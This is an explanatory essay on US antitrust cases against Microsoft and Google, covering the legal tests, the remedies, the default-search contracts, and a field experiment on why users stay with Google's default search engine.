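Microsoft's last argument on monopoly maintenance was that its conduct could not be said to have preserved a monopoly that might have survived anyway. Jackson had found insufficient evidence that Navigator and Java would have brought real competition to operating systems by then if Microsoft had left them alone.

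The D.C. Circuit asked whether excluding young rivals is the kind of conduct reasonably capable of contributing significantly to continued monopoly power, and whether Navigator and Java were plausible threats at the time. It answered yes to both, and did not require the government to prove what would have happened without Microsoft's conduct. Nobody can reconstruct how a product would have developed if its rival had behaved lawfully, and requiring such proof would encourage monopolists to exclude rivals early, before they had proved to be a threat. The court preferred to make the company that broke the law bear the uncertainty. It admitted that its test was "rather edentulous" (toothless).

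This leniency applies only to deciding whether the company broke the law. Before breaking up a company, the court wanted clearer evidence that the illegal conduct had created or preserved the monopoly. Without that evidence, an order to stop the conduct should be enough. Mehta applied that distinction in 2025 when he refused to make Google sell Chrome.

The standard protects rivals that are still too weak to prove their worth, when a monopolist can most easily exclude them. But it also lets a court hold a company liable even if its conduct changed nothing, because the court need not find that the rival would have succeeded. Google makes a version of this objection to Mehta's ruling.

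### Why the tying claim went back and the break-up fell

Jackson had also held that Microsoft violated section 1 by tying Internet Explorer to Windows. He applied a per se rule, under which certain ties are illegal regardless of any benefits. Courts applying that rule decide whether the two products are separate largely by asking whether customers want to buy the second product on its own.

The D.C. Circuit thought this test was unfair to new combinations. When the first carmaker built in a starter motor, buyers could still get one elsewhere, so the test would have counted the car and the motor as separate products. Nearly every other operating system also came with a browser, even those from companies without market power, which suggested that the combination had some advantage. Developers, for example, could count on the browser's functions being present on every machine. The judges noted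 that this might justify including the functions but was a weaker reason to stop people from removing the browser.

The court therefore sent the tying claim back for trial under the rule of reason, which weighs harms against benefits, and limited its ruling to software that serves as a platform for other companies' programs. The government would have been at a disadvantage in proving harm in the browser market, because it had already failed to define that market or show that entry was difficult. The court had thrown out a separate claim that Microsoft tried to monopolize browsers for the same reason. The Justice Department dropped the tying claim in September 2001, and no American court ever ruled on it under the new standard.

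Jackson's order of June 2000 would have split Microsoft into two companies, one with Windows and the other with its remaining products, including Office and Internet Explorer. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the order for three reasons. Jackson had held no hearing on the disputed facts, although Microsoft named 23 witnesses it wanted to call. He had explained the remedy in four paragraphs without saying how it would restore competition. He had also designed it for three violations, but the appeals court upheld only the finding of monopoly maintenance, and only in part.

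The appeals judges also doubted that Microsoft would be easy to split, since it had not grown by mergers and had a single sales force and research organization. They gave the case to a new judge because Jackson had talked secretly to reporters while it was pending. In one interview, he explained his break-up order with a story about a trainer who hits a mule with a plank to get its attention.

### The 2002 settlement

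The Justice Department stopped seeking to break up Microsoft and settled with the company in November 2001. Nine states joined the settlement. The other states in the case went to trial before Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly to seek stronger terms but won little more. According to Microsoft's *Legal Newsroom Archive*, the court issued its final judgment on November 12, 2002.

Most of the judgment's terms addressed specific findings. PC makers gained the right to display rival browsers and other middleware on the desktop, to hide Microsoft's own middleware, and to set a rival as the default. Microsoft could not punish them for doing so, and it had to offer the 20 largest manufacturers uniform licence terms, which made hidden retaliation harder. It could no longer pay distributors to promote its middleware exclusively. It also had to disclose the Windows APIs that its own middleware used, and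 to license the protocols that let other companies' servers work with Windows. Three technical experts monitored compliance. The judgment was to last five years, but the court extended parts of it until May 2011.

The remedy let Microsoft keep supplying Internet Explorer free with Windows and leave its code there, as long as PC makers and users could hide the browser. The D.C. Circuit had condemned the mixing of code in 2001, so Massachusetts, the last state to hold out, appealed on that point among others. In *Massachusetts v. Microsoft* (2004), Chief Judge Ginsburg upheld the remedy rather than require Microsoft to remove the code. He reasoned that mixing the code had done harm by discouraging PC makers from offering a second browser, and that letting them hide Internet Explorer addressed this. Removing the code could also have broken other companies' programs that relied on it.

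### Did the case make room for Firefox, Chrome and Google?

The case did not save Navigator. Internet Explorer's share passed 90 percent after the appeals ruling and stayed there for several years. AOL, which had bought Netscape, settled its own suit against Microsoft for $750 million in 2003 and closed Netscape's browser business that summer.

Those who credit the case point mainly to Google. In its early years, most people reached Google through Microsoft's browser on Microsoft's operating system. Microsoft had its own search engine and could have pressed PC makers to keep Google's software off new machines, much as it had with Navigator. The settlement forbade that kind of retaliation. In 2006, Dell agreed to install Google's toolbar and desktop search program on its PCs. The next year, Google complained that Windows Vista's built-in search disadvantaged its desktop program, and Microsoft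 agreed under the settlement to let users and PC makers choose another default.

The Vista episode is the best evidence on this side because it connects a term of the settlement to a change in Microsoft's product. The episode was small, though, since Google earned its money from web search rather than desktop search. Google had also complained in 2006 about the default in Internet Explorer 7's search box, but the Justice Department took no action, partly because users could easily change the default.

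Gates has claimed that the case had a much larger effect. In 2019 he said that it had distracted him, and that people would otherwise be using Windows Mobile instead of Android. He had an obvious reason to blame the case rather than himself. Even if he was right, the distraction came from being sued and would have been much the same if Microsoft had won.

The other explanation is that technology changed. Firefox, which grew out of code that Netscape had made public, appeared in November 2004. Microsoft released no major new version of Internet Explorer between 2001 and 2006. Firefox blocked pop-up ads and opened pages in tabs, and many users thought it safer. Most Firefox users downloaded it, which had become much easier as broadband replaced dial-up. The settlement had let PC makers put rival browsers on their desktops, but Firefox did not depend on that. Mozilla, its developer, got most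 of its money from Google's payments to be the default search engine. Chrome later spread largely by download too, and Google promoted it heavily on its own pages.

Much of computing then moved to phones, where Windows was not dominant. Mehta attributed Google's dominance of mobile search partly to Microsoft "missing" the mobile revolution. Roughly nine in ten PC users still used Windows when the settlement expired, so it is difficult to argue that the remedy restored competition in the PC market, which Microsoft had illegally monopolized.

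The technological explanation fits Firefox better, and the legal one has some support in Google's case, but neither side can show what Microsoft would have done without the lawsuit. Microsoft may have left Google alone because its lawyers were nervous, because it underestimated search, or because users would have been furious. Any restraint could have begun when the government sued in 1998, so comparing the years before and after the settlement would not reveal it. There is also no country where people used Windows unaffected by the case to compare against. Records of what Microsoft's managers considered doing to Google between 2000 and 2006, and why they decided against it, would be better evidence than market shares.

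By then, the software that Gates had feared in 1995 was arriving. Gmail and Google Maps ran in a browser on almost any computer, and many people first used them in Internet Explorer. One interpretation is that winning the browser war had not protected Windows, and that excluding Navigator had only delayed the change. The other is that Microsoft could have made those services work badly in its browser but did not dare to.

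## Whether Google's default deals excluded rivals or rewarded quality

The next big case was against Google, which may have owed some of its early freedom to the Microsoft settlement. Judge Mehta heard the evidence without a jury in the autumn of 2023 and ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that search engines show with their results. He used the D.C. Circuit's test from the Microsoft case, but the facts differed, as Google has stressed ever since. Microsoft got its browser onto the Mac by threatening Apple, whereas Google paid Apple, whose executives testified that Google was the best choice for their customers.

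### What the contracts required

The most valuable contract was Google's agreement with Apple. Google first licensed its search engine for Safari in 2002 and began sharing revenue with Apple in 2005. By the time of the trial, Apple was receiving 36 percent of the revenue from Safari searches. Kevin Murphy, an economist testifying as Google's expert witness, disclosed that figure in open court, though both companies wanted to keep it secret.

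To get the money, Apple had to make Google the default in Safari on iPhones, iPads and Macs. It could still list Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo (a search engine that promises not to track its users) in the settings, and it did. But Apple would lose some of the deal's benefit if it made one of them the default on even one product, or in Safari's private browsing mode. In 2016, the companies added a term requiring Apple to keep using Google in substantially the same way as before. Google had been worried about the suggestions that Apple showed as people typed, because these answered some queries that would otherwise have gone to Google. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and less popular browsers such as Opera had similar but much smaller agreements.

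On Android, Google used two contracts together. Any manufacturer can use the basic Android software for free, but the Play Store comes under a separate licence, the Mobile Application Distribution Agreement. That licence was also free, but it required the manufacturer to preload about a dozen Google apps, including Chrome, and put the Google Search widget on the main home screen. The licence did not stop the manufacturer from adding another company's browser or search app.

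Google signed revenue-share agreements with Samsung, Motorola and the big American carriers, and paid them part of the advertising revenue from searches on their phones. For a phone to qualify, the companies generally had to avoid preinstalling rival search engines on it. They could turn down both the money and the restriction, in some cases for individual models.

### Why the judge treated them as exclusive

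Google's lawyers pointed out that little of this was formally exclusive. The browser agreements let Apple and Mozilla offer other search engines, the Android licence allowed rival apps, and the revenue-share agreements were optional. Google still maintains on appeal that its deals did not restrict device makers and browser developers from promoting alternatives, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Appeals Search Monopoly Ruling*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the revenue-share agreements, some of which prohibited promoting alternatives on the phones they covered.

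Mehta looked at what the contracts left for a rival to buy. A browser has one default search engine, so once a company buys the default on every Apple device, its rivals can't buy the most important position on those devices. Bing could still appear in the settings menu, but few people would see it there. The Microsoft case supported his reasoning, because the D.C. Circuit had treated AOL's deal as exclusive even though it left Netscape a small opening.

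With the Android licence, he relied on how manufacturers behave. They could in theory put a second search box beside Google's, but buyers dislike cluttered phones, and manufacturers did not want to sell them. Dropping Google's box would have meant losing the Play Store, and an Android phone without it would be very difficult to sell. Since manufacturers had to carry Google's search products anyway, they had little to lose by accepting the revenue share. If they refused it, they would give up a large payment to make room for a rival in a worse position on the screen.

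A startup called Branch made software that searched inside the apps on a phone, for example to find a restaurant's page in a delivery app. Its founder, Alexander Austin, testified that phone companies made Branch limit the product because they were afraid of breaching their agreements with Google. Branch did not offer a general search engine. The episode suggests that Google's partners were more cautious than their contracts required, which the text of the contracts alone would not show.

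The finding of exclusivity is easiest to defend for the revenue-share agreements and hardest for the browser agreements. Apple chose to build Safari with a single default, and any deal for a single position shuts out everyone else from it. If that alone made a contract exclusive, every monopolist's deal for such a position would be exclusive. The government's better evidence is that Google paid for more than the position. Its terms required Apple to make Google the default throughout Safari, and the 2016 term also discouraged Apple from answering more queries itself. Under a looser contract, Apple could have earned its share on each search sent to Google while trying DuckDuckGo in private browsing or Bing on the iPad.

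### How much of the market the contracts covered

The judge accepted calculations by Michael Whinston, an MIT economist who testified for the government, on where Americans' searches began.

| Where the search began | Share of US queries |
|---|---|
| Safari's default on Apple devices | 28% |
| Android devices covered by Google's contracts | 19.4% |
| Firefox and other independent browsers | 2.3% |
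| Chrome downloaded by the user | about 20% |
| Everywhere else | about 30% |

The first three rows together make up the "half of all queries" in the case. The contracts also covered about 45 percent of the text-ad market by revenue. Downloaded copies of Chrome were outside the contracts, but they used Google by default, and Mehta thought they made the foreclosure worse. The contracts and Chrome downloads together left rivals to compete on equal terms for only about 30 percent of queries.

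The Chrome figure also helps Google, because these people chose to install its browser. Their searches were closed to Bing in practice, but nobody had paid Dell or Apple to send them to Google. It is reasonable to exclude these searches from the market left to rivals, but not to attribute them to the illegal contracts.

Google's share of US queries rose from 80 percent in 2009 to 89.2 percent in 2020, and on phones it reached almost 95 percent. Its payments to distributors grew to more than $26 billion in 2021. The rise in share is consistent with the contracts protecting Google, but people were also moving from computers to phones, where Google's share was higher. That move would have raised its total share even if its share on each kind of device had stayed the same, so the trend alone does not show whether the contracts made a difference.

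### The four harms

In his 2025 remedies decision, Mehta restated his finding that the agreements harmed competition in four ways: they foreclosed much of the market, denied rivals scale, weakened the incentive to invest in search, and let Google raise the price of text ads.

Murphy argued that the court should measure foreclosure by counting only the searches that rivals would have won without the contracts, and Google's academic supporters repeat this argument in the appeal. Mehta instead counted all the searches the contracts covered and asked separately whether the contracts had helped Google keep its monopoly. This approach fits the lenient test in the Microsoft ruling.

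Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Bing did in more than 17 years. Whinston compared 3.7 million different search phrases typed into the two engines. On computers, 93 percent of the phrases appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. On phones, 98.4 percent appeared only on Google. Both companies get enough searches for "weather" or "Taylor Swift" to learn which results people want. Bing is at a disadvantage on rare searches, such as the opening hours of a bakery in a small town, for which Google may have a few dozen past clicks to learn from and Bing none.

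Google replied that each additional click improves a search engine less than the one before, and that newer language models make search engines less dependent on clicks. Mehta accepted the first point but found that click data still mattered, particularly for rare queries and recent events. He also found that AI had not eliminated the need for this data, at least by the time of the trial.

It is harder to say how much of the gap the contracts caused. Google was well ahead before the period at issue, and a larger search engine would have collected more data with or without the contracts. Mehta conceded in 2025 that default bias and network effects (the advantages that grow with the number of users) "did not arise because of Google's exclusive dealing". He found that the contracts ensured Google would "reap the greatest benefit from these market forces". The contracts widened a lead that Google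 already had, but he did not estimate by how much.

The first part of the claim about investment is that Google itself had less reason to improve. In 2020, Google studied the effect of making its search results significantly worse and concluded that it would not lose search revenue. Judge Mehta compared this to a monopolist's power to raise prices. A company that can let its product get worse without losing money is under little pressure from rivals. The study doesn't show that Google let its results get worse, and he found that it had kept innovating.

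The other part concerns companies that might have entered the market, above all Apple. In 2020, Google estimated that running a general search engine would cost Apple about $6 billion a year on top of what it already spent on search technology. Apple would also have given up its revenue share from Google. Judge Mehta found that this discouraged Apple from competing. He also recorded Google's reply that there was "zero evidence" Apple would have built a search engine under a non-exclusive agreement. Both can be right, because a non-exclusive deal would still have paid Apple for sending searches to Google. The payment therefore discouraged Apple at least as much as the exclusivity did. Of the four harms, this one depends most on guessing what a company would have done.

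The last harm was to advertisers. Google sells text ads in auctions it designs, so the bidders alone don't determine the price. It ranks ads roughly by multiplying each bid by the chance that a user will click. The winner pays just enough per click to stay ahead of the runner-up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shoe shop bids $3 and has a 10 percent chance of a click, while a department store bids $2 and has a 5 percent chance. Their scores are 0.30 and 0.10. The shoe shop wins and needs to pay only $1 to match the department store's score, since $1 times 10 percent is 0.10. Now suppose Google treats the department store's chance as 8 percent. Its score rises to 0.16, and the shoe shop has to pay $1.60 for the same click. Google called this kind of adjustment "squashing" because it squeezes the difference between the bidders.

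Google's staff used several such "knobs" to raise prices, often by 5 to 15 percent at a time, without considering what rivals charged, and found that advertisers kept buying. Google argued that its ads had also become more useful, so a higher price did not mean worse value. Mehta was not convinced, and there is strong evidence that Google could set prices with little fear of competition. The connection to the contracts is less direct, because it depends on the inference that Bing would have given advertisers an alternative if it had received more searches.

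### Google's answers, and what the judge conceded

Google's main defence was that it won because it was better, and that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it, in the words of its appeal brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that Google credits innovation, investment and "just working harder". Search Engine Roundtable quotes Google as saying that a court that recognized all this and still found it liable made "as basic an error of antitrust law as a court can make".

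Judge Mehta agreed with much of the factual part of Google's argument. He wrote in 2024 that Google "has not achieved market dominance by happenstance", crediting its thousands of skilled engineers and its shrewd business decisions, and he repeated the passage a year later. But he rejected the idea that this settled the case. A company can have the best product and also use contracts to stop others from catching up, much as Microsoft improved Internet Explorer while shutting out Netscape.

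The judge believed what the browser makers said about Google's quality but gave their testimony less legal weight than Google wanted. That is a fairer description than Mulholland's complaint that the court discounted it. Some caution was reasonable because the witnesses worked for companies that Google paid. They could still have been right, and Apple had good reason to want a search engine that its customers liked. But the Bing they were comparing with Google had gone years without most iPhone searches.

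Google also blamed Microsoft for missing the move to smartphones, and Mehta partly agreed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, admitted the mistake, which left Bing without a popular phone of its own. But that cannot fully explain Bing's weakness on phones, because a search engine does not need its own phone. Google was already in Safari when Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, more than a year before anyone could buy an Android phone.

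The hardest objection for the government to answer is that there is "no finding" that Google's customers would have chosen a rival without the agreements, according to the brief quoted by MacRumors. If Apple, Mozilla and Samsung would all have picked Google anyway, it is not obvious what Bing lost because of the contracts.

The trial produced signs that partners wanted more freedom. In 2007, when Apple asked for flexibility over the default in Safari, Google replied that it would not share revenue without default placement. About ten years later, Apple met several times with DuckDuckGo about making it the default for private browsing. DuckDuckGo's founder, Gabriel Weinberg, testified that Apple's contract with Google was the obstacle. However, John Giannandrea, Apple's head of search, testified that he had opposed the idea, partly because DuckDuckGo got most of its results from Bing and he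 doubted its privacy claims. Apple was willing to consider a different default for some searches, but it is unclear whether it would have adopted one.

Mehta's larger answer in 2024 was that distributors' unwillingness to leave Google was part of the problem. He saw no genuine competition for the contracts, although Google said it had won each one competitively. He found that even companies as large as Apple and the carriers had "nowhere else to turn". Leaving Google would have cost them hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so their decision to stay was not evidence that rivals had a fair chance.

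That answer works only if the contracts helped to make the alternatives so poor. If Bing would have been just as weak without them, Apple had no other option because Google was better, which the law allows. When Google raised the point again in 2025, Mehta said that its criticism "goes too far", because he had already found in the liability ruling that the agreements contributed significantly to the monopoly. But he also said that they were not the only reason Google kept it, and that the remedy had to reflect the strength of the causal connection. To hold Google liable under the D.C. Circuit's lenient test, he did not have to find that Bing would have won any contract.

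Google also offered business reasons for the deals, arguing that a browser with a good search engine already set up is convenient, that its payments support Firefox, and that paying phone makers helps Android compete with the iPhone. Mehta replied that these benefits did not require exclusivity. Apple could still choose a default without promising it to Google on every device, and Google could pay Samsung without requiring it to leave other search engines off the phone. His reply is persuasive about the exclusive terms, but it does not settle whether the payments would be lawful on their own, which raises separate economic questions.

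Google also denied that it had a monopoly, arguing that people look for products on Amazon, flights on Expedia and restaurants on TikTok. The judge thought that these sites compete with Google for particular kinds of search but cannot replace a service that answers almost any query. The government had also claimed a monopoly over search ads of every kind, including those on Amazon, but he found that Google lacked monopoly power in that broader market. He also rejected the states' claim that Google had illegally delayed features for Bing in a tool advertisers use to manage campaigns.

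### What would remain if the browser deals were lawful

PPC Land's *google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* describes Google's 100-page opening brief, which seeks to overturn the whole judgment. The passages about Apple and Mozilla have attracted the most attention, and Google has its best facts there because no one forced either company to sign and both praise its search engine. The U.S. Department of Justice argues that the liability findings should stand even if the D.C. Circuit agrees with Google about the browser agreements.

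Without Apple, Mozilla and the other browsers, the case would be much smaller, because the covered share of US searches would fall from about 50 percent to the 19.4 percent on Android devices. The government would then depend heavily on the lower threshold that the Microsoft ruling allows under section 2. The Android contracts contain the clearest evidence of exclusion, including the tie to the Play Store and the terms that kept rival search engines off phones. But much of the data that Bing missed would have come from iPhones, and the argument about discouraging a new competitor was mostly about Apple, so the government would have to show that the Android contracts did enough damage on their own.

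## How strongly defaults hold users

How much damage any of these contracts did depends on what people would have done with a different default. People can stay with a default for several reasons, and what would make them leave depends on the reason.

Someone who slightly prefers Bing may stay with Google because finding the right page in her browser's settings seems like more trouble than the switch is worth. If effort is what keeps people on Google, many should leave once somebody shows them the page and asks which search engine they want.

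A user may also keep a default because she never thinks about it. Inattention affects people with strong preferences as well as weak ones. A forced choice would get their attention, so it should again lead anyone on the wrong search engine to switch to the one they prefer. But if somebody changed a user's default from Google to Bing and then left her alone, she might use Bing for months while preferring Google.

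A user may also stay with Google because she has never used Bing and assumes it is worse. Requiring her to choose a search engine would then change almost nothing, because she would still pick Google. She would have to use Bing for a while before she could change her mind.

### An experiment with 2,354 people

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, designed a field experiment to separate these reasons. In the spring of 2024, they recruited Americans who used Chrome or Edge on a desktop or laptop computer. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used, from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The final analysis covers 1,461 people, after the economists dropped those who searched very little, had no consistent search engine or left early. About 96 percent of them started on Google.

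The economists divided the Google users at random into four groups:

- The control group learned how to change bookmarks, which has nothing to do with search.
- The active choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then got step-by-step help in setting it.
- The default change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. After that, nobody told them to do anything.
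- The switch bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. They then had to choose a default again, with no money attached to the answer.

The few Bing users either made an active choice or got an offer of $10 to use Google for two weeks.

### Most people chose Google until they had used Bing

The experiment's best evidence for Google's side is that only 1.2 percent of Google users switched to Bing when the economists made them choose a search engine. The active choice group had 149 members, so 1.2 percent is about two people and the exact figure means little. But if effort or inattention had been keeping large numbers of would-be Bing users on Google, far more than two would have switched.

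In the switch bonus group, Google users were offered $10 to switch to Bing. Of these, 58 percent switched, and 33 percent of those who switched kept Bing when the payments ended and they had to choose again. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22 percent of searches across the whole group, including those who had turned the money down, compared with 2.5 percent in the active choice group. Selection can't explain this difference, although people who accept $10 to leave Google are probably less attached to it than people who refuse. Both groups chose freely with the same help, and they differed only in whether their members had been given a reason to try Bing first.

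In an exit survey that allowed more than one reason, 66 percent of those who chose to stay with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it. If people learned that Bing was good, Google's default had kept them from finding out how good it was. If they merely got used to Bing, some of the preference for Google may also be habit, formed partly by years of Google defaults. Allcott and colleagues found that their predictions for market shares hardly depend on which explanation is right.

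The experiment also tested how low people's expectations of Bing were. For half of those offered $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results, so that the best links on each page came last. After two weeks, these Google users rated the relevance of Bing's links only slightly lower than they had before trying it, which suggests they had expected Bing to be almost as bad as the reversed version.

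They were right to think Google was better, however. In *Does it matter which search engine is used?*, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2017) gave 64 people in a Hamburg laboratory two search tasks each and let them use any search engine. All of them used Google. The participants then judged results from Google and Bing without knowing which engine had produced them, and rated Google's more relevant. That study is old, but the American participants still favored Google after using Bing. On a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better), those who took the $10 started at an average of −1.4 and moved about half a point toward Bing. Two-thirds of them went back to Google.

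Responses to the different payments show that some people care much more than others about which search engine they use. Bing's share rose to 31 percent among people offered $1 to use it for two weeks, 64 percent at $10, and 74 percent at $25. Many Google users are therefore close to indifferent, while about a quarter would not give it up for $25. General claims about what "users" prefer hide this difference. A default strongly affects which search engine the nearly indifferent users choose but does them little harm, while users with a strong preference lose a lot if they end up with the wrong search engine and don't notice.

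### People who never changed back

In the default change group, 81 percent accepted $10 to use Bing for two days. Of those who then did so, 66 percent were still using Bing after a week, 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months. They were free to switch back from the third day, and they had recently followed instructions for changing the setting.

In the exit survey, 38 percent of those still using Bing said that they wanted to, while 42 percent said that they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort. Bing settled at about 40 percent of searches in the whole default change group, against 22 percent in the switch bonus group, which had to choose again after trying it. Most of that 18-point gap probably comes from people who would have returned to Google if they had been asked to choose again.

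This result is the most useful one for the Justice Department because it contradicts the claim that people leave a default they don't like. It is also awkward, because the people stuck with the wrong product here were Google's customers. The inattention that protects Google as the default would also protect Bing if it were the default.

### Market share and consumer benefit pull apart

To predict what different policies would do, the economists fitted a model to these results. In it, some people never pay attention and keep whatever default they start with. Everyone else eventually compares the two search engines and leaves the default if

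(perceived quality difference) + (personal taste) − (cost of switching) > 0.

The alternative's market share is (1 − φ) × S, where φ is the fraction of people who never pay attention and S is the fraction for whom that sum is positive.

The estimate of φ is 34 percent, with a plausible range of 20 to 41 percent. The estimated cost of switching is less than a cent. The typical Chrome user would want to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or $2.99 after having tried it. Even this 21-cent drop changes many people's choices because so many are nearly indifferent.

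Suppose every Chrome user knew Bing as well as someone who had used it for two weeks. In the model, 18 percent would then prefer it. With Google as the default, only the attentive 66 percent of users can act on that preference, so Bing gets 66 percent of 18 percent, or about 12 percent of Chrome users. With Bing as the default, it gets the same 12 percent plus the inattentive 34 percent, who keep whatever default they are given, for a total of 46 percent. Switching the default therefore raises Bing's share by 34 points without changing anyone's preference.

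The table gives the model's results for the whole US desktop market. Consumer benefit here means consumer surplus, the value people get from a service beyond what they pay for it.

| Scenario | Google's share | Change in consumer benefit, per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Present situation | 88.9% | none |
| No switching effort, inattention or mistaken beliefs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Forced choice in both Chrome and Edge | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
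| Choice screen in Chrome only | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default in both browsers | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

Without any of the three obstacles, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent. This supports the enforcers' argument that Google's share partly reflects something other than quality, but Google would still have three-quarters of the market. The results differ little from those in an earlier version of *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, in which Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) estimated Bing's share at 26 percent in the same scenario and found that 1.1 percent of Google users switched when they had to choose.

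Most of the $5.92 goes to people who now use Bing. Edge users would gain almost $42 a year each and Chrome users only 61 cents, because many people who never changed Edge's default would prefer Google. For the same reason, requiring users of both browsers to choose a search engine would slightly increase Google's share. Anyone who wants choice screens to weaken Google has to decide whether to exclude Edge.

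A choice screen in Chrome alone would reduce Google's market share by just 1.3 percentage points, which is consistent with the small shifts that followed Europe's choice screens. A choice screen removes effort and inattention as reasons for staying with the default, but people still have to choose between a product they know and one they have never tried.

Making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's share by 39 percentage points, but it would leave inattentive people who strongly prefer Google with a search engine they don't want. Their estimated loss of almost $73 a year each is uncertain because the economists had no offers above $25, so they capped the strength of anyone's preference at that amount. With a cap of $50, the loss grows to about $110. The model also omits what advertisers might save if Google had a stronger rival, and any improvements that competition might bring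 to both products.

The Bing scenario represents a payment ban, assuming that Bing would outbid everyone else once Google had to stop paying. Apple executives' praise for Google's product suggests that Apple might instead keep Google without payment. In that case, neither the 39 points nor the $73 would follow.

Economic theory gives some reason to treat a dominant firm's defaults differently from a small rival's. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) concludes that a dominant platform's defaults harm consumers under most plausible conditions if they cover many users. Narrow defaults, which cover few users, can encourage companies to enter the market and invest, especially when a weaker rival holds them. Hovenkamp therefore doubts that choice screens should eliminate all defaults. Bing's default in Edge is narrow in this sense. According to the model, many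 Edge users would be better off today with Google, but that leaves out whatever Microsoft invests in Bing because it can count on Edge's traffic.

To get around the trade-off, Allcott and colleagues propose giving people Bing for two weeks and then making them choose a search engine. In the model, this lowers Google's share by about 15 points and leaves consumers no worse off. In a summary for ProMarket, they combine the idea with a ban on dominant firms buying defaults, and say the goal should be informed choice rather than moving people from Google to Bing. The plan would be hard to carry out because someone would have to decide which rival gets the two weeks, and DuckDuckGo would presumably object to the choice of Bing.

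A rival could also pay users directly to try its search engine. The economists considered a payment of $10 every two weeks, or $260 a year for each user, on top of the rewards Microsoft already gives people for searching with Bing. Google would still keep nearly 52 percent of the market. This supports the Justice Department's argument that winning users one at a time is a very expensive substitute for a default.

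### More click data would help Bing only a little

The enforcers also say that defaults give Google the queries and clicks that make its results better. Microsoft let the economists test this with Bing's records. They took 43,991 search terms that nobody had typed into Bing for a year and followed each one through the next year, as Bing collected the first searches and clicks for that term. They measured quality by how often people clicked on the top result.

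The economists counted only the changes in clicking that came from Bing putting a different link at the top. A simple before-and-after comparison would have misled them, because the people searching can also change over time. When a news story breaks, for instance, the first people to search for it may click more than those who later only want to check a date.

They found that each doubling of searches raised the click rate by roughly the same small amount. If Bing had all of Google's data, its click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. Forcing Google to share the data would leave Google's market share at 88.9 percent, partly because most Google users would never learn that Bing had improved. Even if everyone knew exactly how good both search engines were, sharing the data would shift less than half a percentage point of market share.

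People also seem to respond weakly to relevance when they choose a search engine. The reversed results cut clicks on Bing's top link by 15 percentage points but lowered Bing's later market share by only 3.4 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The true effect could be as large as 9 points. The predicted effect of sharing data stays small even if the economists assume the strongest response that their results allow.

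These findings help Google more than the enforcers, who want Google to keep sharing data. They weaken the case for Mehta's emphasis on scale but don't refute it. He thought clicks mattered most for rare queries, and almost 39 percent of Bing's searches are for terms that people typed fewer than 100 times in a year. A small average gain could include large gains on some of those. The economists call this part of their work speculative, and it covers only clicks and queries, not the cost of crawling and indexing the web. It also describes Bing, which already had a lot of data. If each doubling of data brings about the same gain, a newcomer starting with almost none should gain considerably more than Bing would.

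### The sample and the researchers' ties

The participants came from Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research. They were younger, better educated and better paid than American adults in general. Adjusting for age, income and education gave similar results, but it can't correct for the participants' habit of doing things online for small sums. They may be unusually willing to try Bing for $10 and unusually good at changing a setting. The findings about Bing users come from only 65 people, two-thirds of whom said they used Bing for its rewards.

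The experiment also compared only Google and Bing. A privacy-focused search engine might appeal to different people, and the experiment did not test whether its findings apply to AI assistants.

Three of the five economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the search records. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, had consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. The 2025 version carries a note that at least one of the five had disclosed further relationships. According to ProMarket, Microsoft had no right to review the paper. The economists also registered their plan of analysis before collecting any data, which limited their freedom to pick convenient results. The results favour neither company consistently, and they include two findings unfavourable to Microsoft, that more data would barely help Bing and that a forced choice would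 send some of its users to Google.

### Edge, Firefox and Safari

The trial against Google produced evidence from many more people, though they were not randomly assigned to groups. Bing, the default on Edge, had about 80 percent of searches there, and Google had about 20 percent. Mehta accepted that some Edge users might prefer Microsoft's products, but did not think loyalty alone could explain such a high share when Bing had so little of the market elsewhere.

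Google's defenders point instead to its 80 percent share on Windows as a whole. Geoffrey Manne, president of the International Center for Law & Economics, concludes that "a default placement is worth very little if your product isn't any good" (quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly*).

Both figures are accurate, but neither measures the effect of a default. People who care about having Google tend to leave Edge, so those who remain are the ones who mind Bing least. In the experiment, only 14 percent of Bing users moved to Google when they had to choose, and in the model about two-thirds of Edge users would stay with Bing even without any obstacles. On that evidence, Bing's default in Edge holds a minority of its users against their preferences, and Mehta's comparison overstates its power. Manne's argument is also too strong. Chrome installations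 are evidence only about the people who installed it, many of whom made an effort to get what they wanted, and not about the people who didn't.

Firefox is a rare case of a browser changing its default search engine for everyone in a country at once. Mozilla's 2014 deal with Yahoo, worth $375 million a year, covered the United States. Yahoo's share of searches in Firefox rose quickly, which is consistent with many people keeping the default, although others changed it back. Mitchell Baker, Mozilla's chief executive at the time of the trial, testified that Yahoo had promised fewer ads and less tracking but then added more ads, and that people left Firefox during those years. Mozilla ended the deal in 2017 and returned to Google.

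Mozilla clearly believed that a bad default had driven users away. It is unknown how many left because of Yahoo, since Firefox was losing users to Chrome before the change and kept losing them after Google returned as the default. The case also shows that browser developers can lose users to other browsers if they pick an unpopular search engine, an effect the experiment could not measure. This gives developers a reason to prefer Google that is unrelated to exclusive terms.

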